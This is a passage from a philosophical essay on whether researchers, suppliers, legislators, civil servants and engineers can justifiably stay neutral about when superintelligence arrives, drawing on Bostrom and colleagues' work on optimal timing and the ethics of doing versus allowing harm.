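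A plumber can reasonably say that he has no influence on when superintelligence arrives, but an AI researcher can't be so sure, because relatively few people do AI research. Suppose 100,000 people did all of it, and a year of their work brought superintelligence a year closer. On average, each of them would bring it about five minutes closer per year, and about 600 people die worldwide in five minutes. One extra researcher probably matters less than this, since colleagues would do some of her work if she left. But if superintelligence would save many of those 600 people, or if five minutes of extra safety work would save more, her effect on the date is not negligible.

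This defence is also too weak, because it shows that trying to change the date may be a waste of effort, as voting may be in a safe constituency, but not that trying would be wrong. The lens maker could cause a delay of years by refusing to supply chip factories, so she can't use this defence.

The lens maker may appeal instead to the difference between doing harm and allowing it. Most people think a surgeon must not kill one patient to save five others with the organs, even though the five will then die. Similarly, she might say that causing a delay would make her responsible for the deaths during it, while leaving the date alone would only allow other people's choices to take effect.

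Some of this idea's appeal may come from bias. Bostrom and Ord mention research on omission bias, the tendency to prefer a greater harm from doing nothing to a smaller harm from acting, even when acting seems to break no moral rule. But the surgeon's case suggests that the distinction is more than a bias, and many philosophers defend it.

The lens maker's neutrality is hard to justify because her ordinary sales already help AI to advance. If she keeps selling and a launch later kills everyone, she will have helped to cause those deaths. If she stops, she only withholds her help, and patients who die during the delay die of their illnesses. The distinction between doing and allowing therefore seems to give her more reason to stop than to continue. It justifies neutrality much better for bystanders, such as a neighbour who could break into a data centre at night but stays at home.

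A third defence is humility, since perhaps nobody is wise enough to choose a date for eight billion people. This is a good reason not to impose a date by force or deceit, whether by hurrying development or by stopping it. But the default date results from decisions by investors, company heads and governments, most of whom never asked the public. If the lens maker keeps selling her lenses out of humility, she leaves the choice to these people, and she has no particular reason to think them wiser than she is. A humble person could instead publish what she knows about chip production and support a public decision.

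Governments are even less able to stay neutral. A parliament must have some policy on chip exports, data-centre taxes and employment, and each policy affects how fast AI develops, whatever the policy's purpose. Bostrom concludes that it would be useful to know whether such an effect is desirable.

An abstaining legislator still has to estimate how much harm delaying the singularity would do, even if she doesn't intend the delay. She might vote for a data-centre tax because the electricity grid needs money, and treat the delay as a side effect. Her intention alone doesn't justify the vote, because the usual moral rule about side effects also requires the intended good to be large enough to justify the foreseen harm. Under this rule, a doctor may give a painkiller that slightly shortens a dying patient's life, but not one that will kill a healthy patient with a headache.

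If the tax delayed superintelligence by a month, about 5 million people could die whom a successful launch would have saved. The extra month of safety research could save more people than that or fewer, depending on the level of risk. Either effect could easily matter more than the money for the grid, so a legislator who ignores both may be ignoring the policy's largest consequence.

Someone who wants to stay neutral about the date of the singularity could try to keep it fixed by pairing a tax that delays AI by a month with a subsidy that speeds it up by a month. But she would no longer be abstaining, and would have to defend the default date as the right one to protect.

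Abstention is therefore defensible as a rule for private people who have no special part in building AI and who believe that others have a right not to have their future changed by force or fraud. They may still argue and vote, unless they also hold the less plausible view that persuasion is a kind of interference. For people whose ordinary work advances AI, abstaining amounts to helping bring about a singularity at whatever date results from their customers' and employers' decisions.

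### The duties of officials

A civil servant can defend his neutrality without claiming to know anything about the best date for a singularity. His authority comes from an elected government. If he weakened his advice about data centres because he privately wanted a delay, he would be using public power for a purpose that voters had not approved. A colleague who wanted haste could slant advice the other way, and ministers would no longer know whom to believe. Britain's Civil Service Code requires officials to serve governments of different parties equally well, and to resign if, in the end, they cannot carry out their instructions.

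This argument works best for people who advise or carry out decisions, and much less well for the minister, whose job is to choose between policies. She may want to be fair to all citizens, but that won't make her neutral about the date. The best launch date for people with little time left is generally earlier than the best date for the young and healthy, so whatever date she supports, some citizens would do better with another. The same is true of the default date, so leaving the matter to the market doesn't avoid the conflict.

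People's age and health aren't enough to infer when they would want superintelligence to arrive. Bostrom gives several reasons why their stated preferences may not match their narrow interests. A grandmother may want more caution for her grandchildren's sake, an investor may want speed for profit, and people of the same age may disagree about how dangerous AI is. Bostrom and colleagues add that someone who cares very little about years of life far in the future might want superintelligence to arrive only when she is about to die, since she would then risk almost nothing. A fair process therefore has to ask people for their views as well as count their remaining years.

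An adviser can help by showing which facts and values lead to which date. Bostrom and colleagues try to be "somewhat neutral" between political outlooks by describing how the prospect of superintelligence should change whatever policy a person starts from. For instance, they ask whether a government should care more or less about economic equality than it does now, and in what way, rather than how much it should care overall. They compare this to a field of arrows that gives a direction of change from every starting point. The approach is useful only if the arrows form a pattern, because otherwise it would be little more than a list of separate advice for each outlook.

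Different aims can favor different timing. Bostrom and colleagues want humanity to reach its full potential eventually, and they also want progress to come soon enough to benefit people alive now. They say the weight of each aim depends on a person's values. A neutral adviser to a minister would therefore have to give her more than one answer, because giving only one would make part of the decision for her. He could tell her that, in the worked example with a starting risk of 50%, the best wait is 9.4 years for the average person alive now and about 38 years for humanity's survival. He should also explain how far each figure depends on guesses about safety research.

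Democratic legitimacy has limits too. A launch in one country could kill people in every other country, who did not vote for its government, and future generations have no vote anywhere. An official who follows instructions can therefore help a legitimate government impose a risk on billions of people who never authorised it. That does not entitle him to sabotage the policy in secret, since he could be wrong and nobody could hold him to account. But neutrality shouldn't stop him from including the danger to foreigners in his advice, or from objecting through official channels if a minister tells him to leave it out. His duty to serve the government does not extend to helping a minister mislead the public by publishing a safety estimate he knows to be false.

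An engineer at an AI company who says he is only doing his job has a weaker claim to neutrality than a civil servant does. The civil servant may have to draft a plan for faster development this year and a moratorium after the next election, and his ministry would carry out either policy. The engineer's employer wants more capable AI whoever wins the election, so doing his job well pushes the date of a singularity earlier. He may have good reasons to do it, but they would have to be reasons for building superintelligence at that pace.
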